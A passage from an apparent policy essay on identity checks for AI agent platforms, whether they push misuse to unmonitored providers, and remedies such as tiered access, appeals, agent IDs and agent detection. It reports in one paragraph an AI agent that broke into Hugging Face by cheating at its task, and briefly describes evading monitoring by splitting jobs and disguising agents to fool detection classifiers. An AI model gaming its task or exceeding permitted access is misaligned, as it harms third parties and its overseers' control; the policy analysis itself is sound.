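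An online offender can change providers without travelling and download a tool that does the difficult part for him, whereas a burglar has to travel to a new neighbourhood and get to know it. The percentages from street crime therefore shouldn't be used as estimates of s for agent platforms. The reasoning behind them is more useful, because people online also differ in how much they want to offend, what alternatives they know of and how much trouble they will take. Some of the attack services' customers did not notice the seizures, and their software went on sending attack requests for months to websites that no longer worked.

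The crime studies also have gaps where software is most likely to differ. Most looked for displacement only in neighbouring areas, over a short period. Few tests looked for a switch to different targets, but a third of those found one. Changes of method are even harder to measure. After one scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, more burglars got in at the front, though burglary in the area fell substantially overall. An attacker who replaces a supervised model with a private one has also changed method, and counting crimes in neighbouring areas would not detect that change.

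Knowing exactly how many offenders move would settle only part of the condition, because those who move may also become more harmful. If 10 per cent moved and became ten times as harmful, the result would still be bad even though displacement was only partial.

### Two communities that left Reddit

A closer comparison comes from Reddit, a site hosting thousands of discussion communities. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers fitted separate lines to each community's daily activity before and after the move, then measured the gap between the lines on the day of the move. The drop in daily posts equalled 55 per cent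 of the earlier daily average in the Trump community and 73 per cent in the incel community.

The post totals are less encouraging, because both communities lost most of their active members without losing most of their output. In the 120 days after the move, the Trump community had 52 per cent fewer people posting than in the 120 days before, and the incel community had 87 per cent fewer. But the Trump site carried 2.67 million posts, about 10 per cent fewer than before, and the incel site carried about 411,000, or 15 per cent more. The totals include some spam, and activity on the Trump site rose late in the period, possibly because of the protests after George Floyd's killing.

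Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a reason for this by tracing people who kept the same username when they moved. On Reddit, those who later moved had written an average of 127 posts in the Trump community, compared with 37 for all its users. In the incel community, the averages were 320 and 20. The people who moved had been the most active, so an average across all users is again misleading.

Moving did not generally make the matched users more active. The most active quarter of them cut their posting by roughly three-quarters. But matched users were only about a fifth of the people on the Trump site and 13 per cent of those on the incel site, so newcomers and people with new usernames may have behaved differently.

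Among Trump-community posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as highly toxic rose after the move by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 per cent of the earlier average. The incel community showed no significant change. This only weakly supports the idea that people become worse once they leave moderation, and offensive posts are a poor guide to fraud or hacking. There is better evidence that losing many users may reduce the harm very little.

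### Objections to the fifth premise

Supervised platforms may already be missing most misuse. Anthropic calls its published cases notable rather than typical, and does not estimate how much misuse it misses. If monitoring prevents only 1 of the 15 units of harm in the earlier example, h0 is 14 and even the total of 10.8 is an improvement, provided identity checks still limit those who stay to 6 units.

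Even late detection has some value. Anthropic reconstructed how GTG-20006 chose its targets, built its tools and replaced malware that security products had caught, and says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. A duty that drives users away from this kind of monitoring therefore does more harm as the monitoring improves.

A second objection to the premise is that identity records can be useful even when they prevent nothing at the time. One attack-service operator was arrested in 2018 after an investigation of his account at Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack. That account was linked to his Google account. Chan and colleagues compare identity records for agents with those of internet providers, which can share information about their users in a criminal investigation. Such records could lead to arrests that prevent later crimes,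 and fear of arrest could raise d by making some people give up.

But fear of arrest can deter people even when nobody has checked their identity. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for attack services that using them was illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Verified names are most useful against people who use their own accounts carelessly, and least useful against those who steal a key or borrow somebody's identity.

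Some people may also hope that an unsupervised market would be easier to police once honest users had left. On social media and dating sites, the FBI has trouble picking out trafficking among the many legitimate users. Police can also infiltrate a small criminal market more easily, because its customers have few other places to go. When police closed AlphaBay, an illegal online market, many of its users moved to another market, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server. Around the time of the December 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake attack services, which drew about 7,000 visits in two months and warned people who registered.

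This argument is reasonable for criminals who gather at a shared service, but it fails for a thief who runs a model alone, because police won't find him by infiltrating a market he doesn't use. Displacement may also scatter people instead of concentrating them. No single site replaced Backpage nationally, and some buyers and sellers went to social media, where there were more innocent users to hide among. A duty on AI agent platforms could similarly give the thief cover if it also drives shop owners and hobbyists, with their harmless traffic, to providers that check nobody.

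Finally, some dangerous agents belong to known operators, as when OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, said the agent had cheated at the task it was given rather than gone rogue. Neither identity checks nor keeping every criminal on a supervised platform would have reduced that harm. The fifth premise still holds for people who mean to do harm, but cases like this reduce the share of all agent-related harm that a customer check could increase or reduce. When the operator is known, the victim at least has somebody to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues also propose channels for reporting incidents and "rollbacks" that undo an agent's actions, which could help whether the operator was malicious or careless.

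## Rules that keep legitimate users on supervised platforms

A legislature can limit exclusion by changing the provider's sum, m − c − pL, so that small customers are worth keeping, or by restricting what a provider may do when the sum is negative. Governments have tried both with banks.

### Checks that rise with the danger

A company can avoid excluding most people over their documents by asking for them only when a customer wants a capability that could cause serious damage. Suppose it has 200,000 hobbyists, and only 2,000 of them ever want such a capability. At the Commerce Department's estimate of $39 per check, checking everyone would cost $7.8 million, while checking only the 2,000 would cost $78,000.

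Fewer people would also fail the check. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a consumer credit product for which about one in nine legitimate applicants could not complete the automated identity check, typically because they had lost access to an old email address. If hobbyists failed at that rate, checking everyone would shut out about 22,000 people, while checking only the 2,000 would deny about 220 people a single feature. The failure rate for one credit product is a poor guide to the rate among AI customers, but checking a hundredth of the customers would cut failures about a hundredfold if both groups failed at similar rates.

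Checks that get stricter as the stakes rise weaken the first premise, because platforms spend less to keep harmless customers. They also give people who dislike showing a passport less reason to leave. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, argues that demanding the strongest proof from everyone at entry "exports suspicion from the hardest case to all cases". Kurz would base the proof required on each act and its consequences.

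In cybersecurity, researchers use the term "differential access" for a related idea, in which an AI developer gives defenders better access than attackers. The developer opens low-risk capabilities to everyone, offers riskier ones to vetted customers under closer monitoring, and keeps the most dangerous for a select few. How much access a defender gets depends on how securely it can handle the tool and how many other people rely on its work. A software supplier would therefore tend to get access before a small business, even if both were honest.

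Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes of this kind. The terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and in OpenAI's description of Daybreak, its current name for Trusted Access for Cyber.

| Level of access | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, either company | No application | Reviewing code and fixing known faults |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks and analysing malware |
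| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks and analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and research |

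For Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan, a physical government photo ID and a description of her security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires more. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation must show:

- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its services;
- at least two testers with recognised certificates;
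- a contract, test report or client reference from the past year.

Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, so the identity check adds to behavioural monitoring.

Rejected applicants keep their accounts and their access to the ordinary models, and they can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's individual members must have a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those without one return to standard access. Both outcomes are much milder than a bank closing an account.

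Both companies still refuse some groups. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, relax their refusals only for Red members, so an unpaid researcher with Daybreak Blue gets relaxed refusals only on older models. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. In an earlier October version of its terms, Anthropic listed other factors that could count against an organisation, including its legal environment and whether it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. Banks scored their customers on similar factors.

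Applicants' experiences vary. Graham Helton writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude blocked his security work and that Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied. A user in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* reports passing OpenAI's identity check but still being unable to join, although Anthropic had accepted them instantly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia, a country OpenAI supports, reports about ten failed attempts. These accounts can't show how often either programme rejects legitimate researchers.

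Tiered checks can also miss attackers who stay below the threshold. Like the bank customers who split up cash deposits, an attacker could split a job into requests that each look like ordinary code review, so the lowest tier still needs monitoring that connects requests. OpenAI does not expect its checks to stop all misuse, but says they let it offer riskier capabilities to more defenders.

In banking, FATF changed its international standards in February 2025 to stress that checks should be proportionate to risk, and to have countries encourage simplified checks where risk is lower. The full effect will take years to see because FATF evaluates each country only once every several years. The change lowers c for harmless customers, but a bank that fears a large penalty may still prefer to collect more documents.

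### A safe harbour for providers that do their checks

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a provider from penalty if it properly carried out specified checks. It weakens the first premise by reducing L. At a penalty of $20 million, the AI company loses $49 a year on the hobbyist developer. If the law cuts the penalty to $1 million for a provider that did its checks, the expected penalty falls to $5, and her account makes 60 − 9 − 5 = $46 a year. The company then has a reason to keep all 200,000 hobbyists without being ordered to.

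A government could pay for the checks instead, as Whyte (2024) proposes for British banks in *Debanked*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs. He imagines a customer who brings in £120 a year, costs £20 to serve and seems to carry a risk that costs the bank £150. If the bank knew she was low-risk, it would put that risk at only £50 and earn £50 from her. But finding out would cost £100, so the bank closes her account.

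A subsidy would let the AI company keep that customer without losing money, but not the hobbyist. Even if her checks cost nothing, the company would lose $40 a year on her at the $20 million penalty. A subsidy would help a small hosting company more, because it has few customers to share the cost of setting up a checking system.

Banking offers little evidence about a true safe harbour, because regulators mostly tried to reassure banks instead of shielding them. Woodsome and colleagues found in 2018 that international bodies had worked hard to clarify the rules and that the situation had stabilised to some extent. But the number of correspondent relationships was still falling in mid-2017. The formula would predict this decline if clearer guidance left the penalties unchanged, though banks also had other reasons to cut these relationships.

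The main objection to a safe harbour is that it rewards paperwork. A company could complete every required form, ignore an obvious attack and face only a small penalty. Smaller penalties weaken the incentive to monitor. In the hobbyist example, monitoring that halves the chance of a penalised failure saves the company $50 per customer when the penalty is $20 million. When the penalty is $1 million, it saves only $2.50, so the company would not pay even $3 for it.

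A less generous shield would preserve more of that incentive. The company breaks even on the hobbyist at a penalty of $10.2 million. If the law cut the penalty to $8 million, the company would still make $11 a year on her account, and it would save $20 by halving the chance of failure. A legislature could also withdraw the shield from a provider that ignored its own staff's warnings, as HSBC did over the Ponzi scheme.

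The conditions are hard to write. If the law lists exact steps, providers may take only those steps. If it requires "reasonable" monitoring, a cautious provider may still drop small customers for fear that a regulator will call its efforts unreasonable after an attack.

### Reasons, notice and appeal

A right to an explanation and an appeal addresses the second premise, because it lets legitimate users correct mistakes. Britain has strengthened such rights for bank customers. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) explains that providers must now give at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract, up from two months. They must also give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

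The rules cover contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so most older accounts fall outside them and it is too early to measure their effect. The Treasury expects them to cost providers £76.1 million over ten years. It put no monetary value on the benefits, which it described as a better experience for customers and a "minor to negligible" boost to economic confidence. The regulations have no clause requiring a review.

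The exceptions to these notice rules may also exclude many of the people the rules were meant to help. A bank need not give notice if it cannot complete required customer checks or if there is reasonable suspicion of serious crime, among other exceptions. According to Whyte, British banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from 45,000 in 2017, and in about half the cases the bank could not satisfy itself that the customer was not involved in financial crime. Some of those cases would probably fall under the exceptions.

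Notice before closure also doesn't help most people whose applications a bank rejects, although Britain has separate rules on refusing basic accounts. This gap is serious because the American survey evidence suggests that banks judge groups most openly when deciding whom to accept.

French senators voted unanimously in October 2024 for a bill that would give bank customers the right to know why an account was closed, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale. But a bank sometimes cannot give the real reason. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a customer or business partner may be told only that a case is on hold for manual review, because a fuller answer could reveal a suspicious activity report. If lawmakers required AI companies to file secret reports too, those companies' customers would face the same problem.

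AI companies currently give users only weak rights to appeal decisions about trusted access. If someone fails verification for Daybreak, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

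Human review would not cost much per customer if the company spread the cost over all its customers. If a review costs $50 and one in nine hobbyists fails a check and appeals, reviews add about $5.60 per customer. With the penalty cut to $1 million, the company would still make about $40 a year on each account.

Giving 90 days' notice would be dangerous if an agent were attacking somebody, because the attacker could use that time to finish. A company should be able to suspend such an account immediately and review it afterwards. A mismatch in the spelling of a customer's name is much less urgent, so she could keep ordinary access while a person checked her documents.

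### Bans on refusing whole groups

A ban on refusing customers as a group directly targets the first premise. President Trump's executive order on fair banking, signed in August 2025, comes close to such a ban. It called for banking decisions based on individual, objective and risk-based analysis. It also directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business.

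The OCC's review of nine large banks followed. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to stop their examiners from penalising banks over reputation. These steps remove one motive for refusing groups of customers. But the OCC's review described banks' policies and did not report how many customers regained accounts, so it is not evidence that access improved. And if a bank's main worry was a money-laundering penalty, a change to the rules on reputation would not make a small remittance firm a profitable customer.

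A ban on excluding whole groups is also easy to evade. Banks can already shut out nearly a whole trade by scoring each customer's risk individually, and an AI company could do the same to people in a particular country by demanding a document that few of them have. To catch this, a regulator would need to compare refusal rates between groups and check whether the differences reflected actual misuse.

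If the ban works, an AI company facing the $20 million penalty would lose $9.8 million a year on the 200,000 hobbyists it was forced to keep. It might raise prices to cover the loss, or stop selling small accounts to anyone. The ban would work better alongside a safe harbour, which would make most of those customers worth keeping.

### A right to basic service

France goes further and can order a bank to open an account. Since 1984, anyone without a current account who cannot get one has been able to ask for help. The central bank chooses a bank within one working day of receiving a complete application, and that bank must open the account within three working days of receiving the customer's documents. Basic services are free. This weakens the third premise for legitimate users, who no longer need to find a substitute.

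The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de l'inclusion bancaire, which is chaired by the governor of the central bank, records that the central bank made 23,289 of these orders in 2025, 66 per cent fewer than in 2015. The fall coincided with the spread of simpler payment accounts, so it does not show that French banks became more welcoming. At the end of 2025, 180,024 accounts opened under the scheme were active, and 66 per cent of them were more than four years old, so many people have gained lasting access.

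However, an order does not always lead to an account. The central bank issued 19,801 orders for private individuals in 2025, but banks opened only 16,129 accounts for them. In a 2024 survey, 48 per cent of people who had used the scheme said they had struggled to get the refusal letter they needed to apply. Only 48 per cent of accounts were open three weeks after the order, down from 62 per cent the year before. The right to an account overrides a bank's choice of customers, but the bank must still check them under money-laundering rules. The central bank dealt with 10,000 problems after orders in 2025, very often over the identity documents these rules require.

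Belgium gives businesses a similar right. A chamber within the economy ministry, FPS Economy, appoints a bank for each applicant. According to the ministry, six large banks qualified to provide the service in 2024. *Basic banking service for enterprises*, from the banks' trade body Febelfin, explains that the appointed bank sets its own price, which may depend on the risk, and can still refuse in certain cases. Complaints have continued. A bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives in the 2024–25 session proposed that banks justify their refusals to the ministry, on the grounds that more and more sectors were losing access to payment services.

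An AI version could require large companies to offer a basic agent account with an older model and modest limits. The account need not help attackers much, because anyone can already download open-weight models as good as the best closed models from several months ago. The provider could at least watch for misuse on a supervised platform.

Deciding who has the right would be harder. The French scheme covers people living in France, legal residents of other European Union countries, and French citizens abroad. A similar American law might leave out the foreign customers most at risk of refusal. A right to basic service also would not have helped foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic could not legally serve them without a licence.

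### One check for several platforms

A customer who uses several agent platforms might have to show her passport to each. Reusable verification would let one organisation check her and the others rely on the result, which lowers the checking cost, c. A $39 check would make the hobbyist unprofitable in her first year even at a $5 million penalty, but if three companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $13 and make $22 from her that year.

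Banks have tried sharing due-diligence checks. Kurz describes a registry run by the payments network SWIFT for exchanging due-diligence documents, and Invidem, a shared service that several Nordic banks set up for checks on companies. But under FATF's rules, a bank remains responsible for a customer even if it relied on somebody else's check. Sharing therefore lowers the cost of checking without reducing L, and a nervous bank may repeat the check anyway. Woodsome and colleagues asked regulators to clarify who is liable when shared information is wrong. A law on agent platforms could settle this by extending the safe harbour to companies that rely on an approved checker.

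Shared checks can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly rejects a freelancer and the others copy its decision, she loses access to all of them. *Provable Authority* stresses that a money-laundering alert is evidence for someone to evaluate, not a fact that should follow a person between institutions. Platforms should therefore share proof of the freelancer's identity, but not suspicions about her.

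### Agent IDs that hide the owner's name

In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a way to trace an agent without revealing its owner in every transaction. Suppose the owner of the small online shop wants her agent to buy a software licence. The system would work like this:

1. She registers the agent with an independent registry, which links it to her as its "principal", the legal person responsible for it.
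2. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each business sees a different identifier, so two sellers can't combine their records about her.
3. The registry also stores an agent profile, which can include the models the agent uses, what she has authorised it to do and who she is.
4. The agent shows its identifier to the seller. The seller can ignore it, confirm that it exists or, if the agent permits, ask the registry for part of the profile, such as proof that the agent may spend $200.
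5. If the agent causes harm, an investigator can use a legal process to obtain her identity. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data until then and release only the part required.

Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start this voluntarily, using existing technical standards. A due-diligence law could also let AI companies accept such an identifier instead of collecting passports themselves. This would keep some honest users who would otherwise leave to avoid being identified. *Private Again* (2026) similarly suggests that agent providers keep records and release them only with a judge's authorisation.

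The privacy this offers depends on who can compel the registry to reveal a name. The shop owner would be well protected against a curious seller. A dissident would be safe only if the registry were beyond her government's reach and refused its requests, and she might reasonably be unwilling to rely on that. Detailed profiles could also identify people without their names, since few shops use the same combination of models, permissions and suppliers.

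A registry can make a data breach less likely but more damaging. Suppose ten platforms each hold a copy of a customer's passport, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak every year. The chance that at least one copy leaks in a given year is about 9.6 per cent. If one equally secure registry holds the only copy, the chance falls to 1 per cent. But a leak from the registry could expose every customer at once and reveal which agents they run. Hadfield and colleagues warn about centralised registries for this reason and want to limit the data collected for IDs. Storing names separately from identifiers would help, because a thief would have to break into both stores.

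The registry may also fail to identify the person behind a company. In August 2026, the US Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Banks must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account, but if an agent registry has no such rule, an attack could be traceable only to a shell company. The registry also wouldn't stop a criminal who pays somebody else to register his agent.

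People without documents gain the least. If the registry demands a passport, a refugee who fails its check could lose access to every platform that relies on it. Kurz would let notaries, public officers and similar authorities vouch for people who lack a national digital identity. France already allows something similar for victims of domestic violence, who can prove their address when applying for a bank account with a certificate from an approved organisation or from whoever is housing them.

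A charity or university could also register as the principal for a refugee's agent. It would then have to answer for whatever the agent did, and might become as selective as a bank. The refugee would still need a basic level of access that requires no ID.

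## Rules that make leaving supervised platforms less useful

A thief who leaves a supervised platform still has to deal with other businesses when his agent buys something, logs in to an account, rents a machine or collects money. Each of those businesses could ask who is responsible for the agent. The more of them ask, the less an agent can do from a less-monitored provider. This weakens the third premise, that people who leave can find an adequate substitute. Governments can also try to monitor some of the activity that has moved by extending the duties to more hosts and having providers share reports of abuse.

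### One purchase by an unregistered agent

Suppose the thief runs an open-weight model on a server whose owner asks no questions, and tells his agent to buy a $900 laptop with a stolen card. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, describes three checks that a shop could run on any important request from an agent:

1. **Who sent this?** The shop looks for the digital signature of whoever runs the agent. The thief's agent has no signature the shop recognises, so the shop refuses the order.
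2. **What did the person allow?** Suppose the thief hijacks an honest customer's agent, which does have a valid signature. If she had allowed it to spend up to $200 on software, the laptop falls outside her permission.
3. **Does it exceed the shop's own limits?** Even if her permission were broad enough, the shop could ask her to confirm an unusual order, and she would say no.

Some of the technology for the first check exists. Visa (2025) introduced a "Trusted Agent Protocol" to help merchants distinguish the agents it approves from malicious bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent attaches a signature to its request. The merchant reconstructs the signed text from the details of the request and tests the signature with the agent's public key. A signature the thief copied from somebody else's request would not match the details of his own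 request.

Payment companies and banks are a further obstacle to leaving supervised platforms, but they may know too little to help. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The payment would therefore have to include a record of that authorisation.

Two pilots reported in November 2026 tried this between companies. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes one in which the billing company Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate an agent before it pays an approved invoice through another firm, BILL. In the other, an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and could request currency exchanges. Kinexys's agent compared each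 request with a signed mandate, then carried it out, passed it to a human or refused it. The companies in both pilots had agreed to cooperate beforehand, so the results are poor evidence of how a shop would handle an unfamiliar agent. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work in September on recognising trusted agents across their networks.

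Signatures could also reduce exclusion. A payments executive told Daly that fraud systems may flag a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, although such purchases are routine for an agent. The owner of the small online shop would have less trouble buying her software licence if her agent could prove it was acting for somebody.

### Making the checks compulsory

A shop has little reason to check agents if it loses sales by doing so. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that some businesses prefer not to know who they are dealing with, and that others, such as money launderers, want anonymity. Agents can also lie about who they belong to, and accident victims never get a chance to check the agent that caused the accident.

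Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A national registry would record each A-corp's owners, its public keys, and limits on what particular agents could do for it, such as a spending cap. Agents taking significant actions would have to present an A-corp's credentials, and businesses would have to verify them. Penalties for failing to check might include joint liability. Businesses would not normally learn the owner's name, much as with pseudonymous agent IDs.

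An A-corp would give agents and their owners something to lose by operating outside the system. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that sell computing to prefer registered customers, because they could enforce a contract against an A-corp but not against an anonymous agent. This seems right for companies that sell on credit, but a company that takes cryptocurrency in advance has much less need for an enforceable contract.

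The proposal has two further weaknesses. Owners would normally risk only the money they had put into the A-corp, so a thief could register one with $500 in it. Courts can hold owners personally liable for underfunded companies, but they would have to find the thief first, and he may have paid somebody else to register. Joint liability could also lead shops to de-risk. A shop that makes $3 on an order may block every agent rather than risk a penalty for accepting a bad one, which would exclude honest users whose AI companies had never refused them.

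Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version that would apply only to high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This would spare most small shops but also let the thief's laptop order through. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for legal entities like A-corps, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. They doubt that legal personhood is necessary for accountability, and warn that people could use it to shift liability onto an agent.

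### An agent in the user's own browser

All these checks depend on the shop knowing it is dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues would not require people shopping for themselves to show new identification, so an unregistered agent could avoid the rule by passing for a person. Loosemore considers this the central uncertainty. When an agent works in a customer's own browser, the shop may receive the same account details, cookies and device signals as it would if the customer were clicking.

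A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how this works. Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using Amazon's site. The user's computer carries out those instructions, so Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon. Amazon sued, alleging that the Assistant had not identified itself as an agent, and in March 2026 won a preliminary order barring the Assistant.

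An appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. The court reasoned that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It left the ruling in place on 10 September, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon may still have a claim for breach of its terms of service, and the result could differ for an agent that contacts a website from its company's own servers. For now, anti-hacking law gives websites little help against agents that work through a user's computer. A legislature that wanted agents to declare themselves would probably have to pass a new law.

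Websites can also try to detect undeclared agents. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents were easy to distinguish by their behaviour. For example, their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people moved the mouse continuously. A classifier trained on such differences and on details of each browser detected all seven agents, while free tools from Cloudflare, a large web security company, fully blocked only one.

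In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier could use different technical signals to name the tool behind each visit or recognise a human. It was right 60 per cent of the time using network addresses alone, and 81 per cent when it also used the way each visitor set up an encrypted connection. Most of the remaining errors were mix-ups between agents running on a user's own machine, which share that machine's connection. Adding browser details raised accuracy to 99 per cent. Modes meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect, because they produced combinations of settings that real browsers rarely have.

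These results are encouraging for websites, but both classifiers were trained on examples of every agent they had to recognise. In the first study, the classifier did much worse on an unfamiliar task when it relied on behaviour alone. In the second, the human visits came from the researchers' own machines. Wang and colleagues also found that the agents were not trying to evade detection, and they expect an arms race once some do. A thief could, for example, program his agent to make the mouse pointer wander.

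Detecting an agent also doesn't show whether anyone authorised it. Loosemore therefore recommends limits on the action itself, such as spending caps, fresh confirmation and a way to undo the result, which work whether a person or an agent is clicking. The thief could still attempt purchases but, much like an ordinary card fraudster, would face the same obstacles at every shop.

These checks do much less to stop attacks. A shop can require a credential before it accepts an order, but its checkout page has to be open to strangers, so an agent can probe that page for flaws without presenting one.

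### Duties on scarce inputs

A duty is harder to escape if it applies to something a dangerous project needs and few businesses supply, such as large-scale computing. Heim and colleagues would focus suppliers' duties on customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. These customers have only a few suppliers to choose from. Heim and colleagues would also cover companies that own their data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid the duty by calling its use internal.

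Checks on DNA orders also work the same way whichever AI model the customer used. Somebody could use a private model to design a dangerous virus, but they would still need physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Laboratory machines that make DNA on site weaken this check. Hadfield and colleagues name synthesising biological materials, renting AI chips and opening bank accounts as activities for which an agent might have to supply more than an ID.

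Bank payments are scarce in a different sense. There are thousands of banks, but nearly all already have to identify their customers, so switching banks doesn't avoid the check. A thief can run his agent without a bank, but he will probably want to turn what he steals into money he can spend eventually.

None of these duties would cover most small agents. The server that GLM-5.3 needs is far below the threshold in November's American export rule, and a smaller model runs on a home computer. An agent that tries stolen passwords or writes fraudulent emails needs no DNA and may never make a payment. Duties on scarce inputs therefore protect well against a few of the worst harms but do little to prevent everyday crime.

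### Limits on what agents can pay for

Governments could also restrict agents' use of ordinary payment systems. Hadfield and colleagues discuss compliance checks before an agent can pay, limits on the kinds of transaction it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They mainly worry that an agent might accumulate money faster than regulators could respond, whether on a criminal's instructions or, in future, on its own.

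They warn that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency. This is the displacement argument again, except that agents would move instead of customers. They worry about cryptocurrency because it is easy to start using, has no built-in identity check and doesn't let anyone reverse a payment.

One proposed remedy is to train models to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human authorises it. This could stop a badly supervised agent from switching to cryptocurrency when a bank payment fails. It wouldn't stop a thief, who could give the authorisation himself.

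The risk of displacement also depends on where the government sets the limits. The shop owner has no reason to look for another way to pay if her agent can spend $200 without further checks, but she might give up on agents or try a stablecoin if every payment requires a full review. Checks that become stricter as the amount rises would keep most honest payments visible to banks.

### Covering every host or only the large ones

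Exempting small firms from a duty saves a lot of money. Suppose a country has 100 hosting companies, and the ten largest have 95 per cent of the customers. Suppose also that a checking system costs each company $1 million to set up, which is roughly what one small host estimated for the 2024 American proposal. Covering only the ten largest would cost $10 million instead of $100 million and still reach nearly all customers.

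Dangerous users can choose any of the 90 exempt hosts, so the exemption isn't the good trade-off it would be if they were spread among hosts like everyone else. The exempt hosts provide the refuge required for the third premise to hold, and they may advertise their lack of checks. The .cn registry's rules failed to reduce spam for much the same reason, since spammers could still use other domain-name endings.

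A better exemption would depend on what the customer rents, not on the host's size. Many small hosts sell only cheap servers for websites. A thief can run an agent's directing software on one, but he must get a capable model elsewhere. If he uses a supervised AI company's model, that company can read his requests, so exempting the cheap server does little harm. The law could require checks from any host that rents out a machine able to run a leading open-weight model. Far fewer customers need such machines, and splitting a model between several hosts to stay below the threshold would make it very slow.

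The duty would still not cover small models. The threshold would also have to fall as these models improved, which would bring more honest customers under the duty each year. A later start date or a shared checking service could reduce the cost for small hosts that have to check customers, without exempting them permanently.

### Resellers and foreign providers

A due-diligence duty can fail when people use a service through a reseller instead of buying it from the provider, as happened when Chinese AI companies got access to Claude. If a law covers only the first sale, the provider will have no record of anyone who gets the service through the reseller.

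The card industry has faced this problem with companies that accept payments on behalf of many small merchants. Arbel and colleagues cite guidance in which Visa expects those companies to screen the merchants and keep monitoring them. An AI law could similarly require resellers to identify their own customers, and require the original provider to cut off resellers whose accounts repeatedly show abuse. The provider would not have to collect identity documents from each of the reseller's customers, but it would need a separate label for each one so that it could block one user without shutting out the rest. Without these labels, a cautious provider might drop resellers altogether.

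Foreign providers are harder to regulate. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. They also recognise that close supervision may make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that countries could recognise each other's registered agents and that if large economies acted first, others would have a strong incentive to follow.

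Checks by shops and banks give a government some influence in the meantime. It can't compel a foreign host to identify the thief, but it can tell domestic banks to refuse payments from unregistered agents. This works only if foreigners can register easily. If a Kenyan developer's agent can't get credentials that an American bank accepts, the rule will exclude her along with the thief and may give her more reason to use an unregulated service.

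### Shared reports and behavioural monitoring

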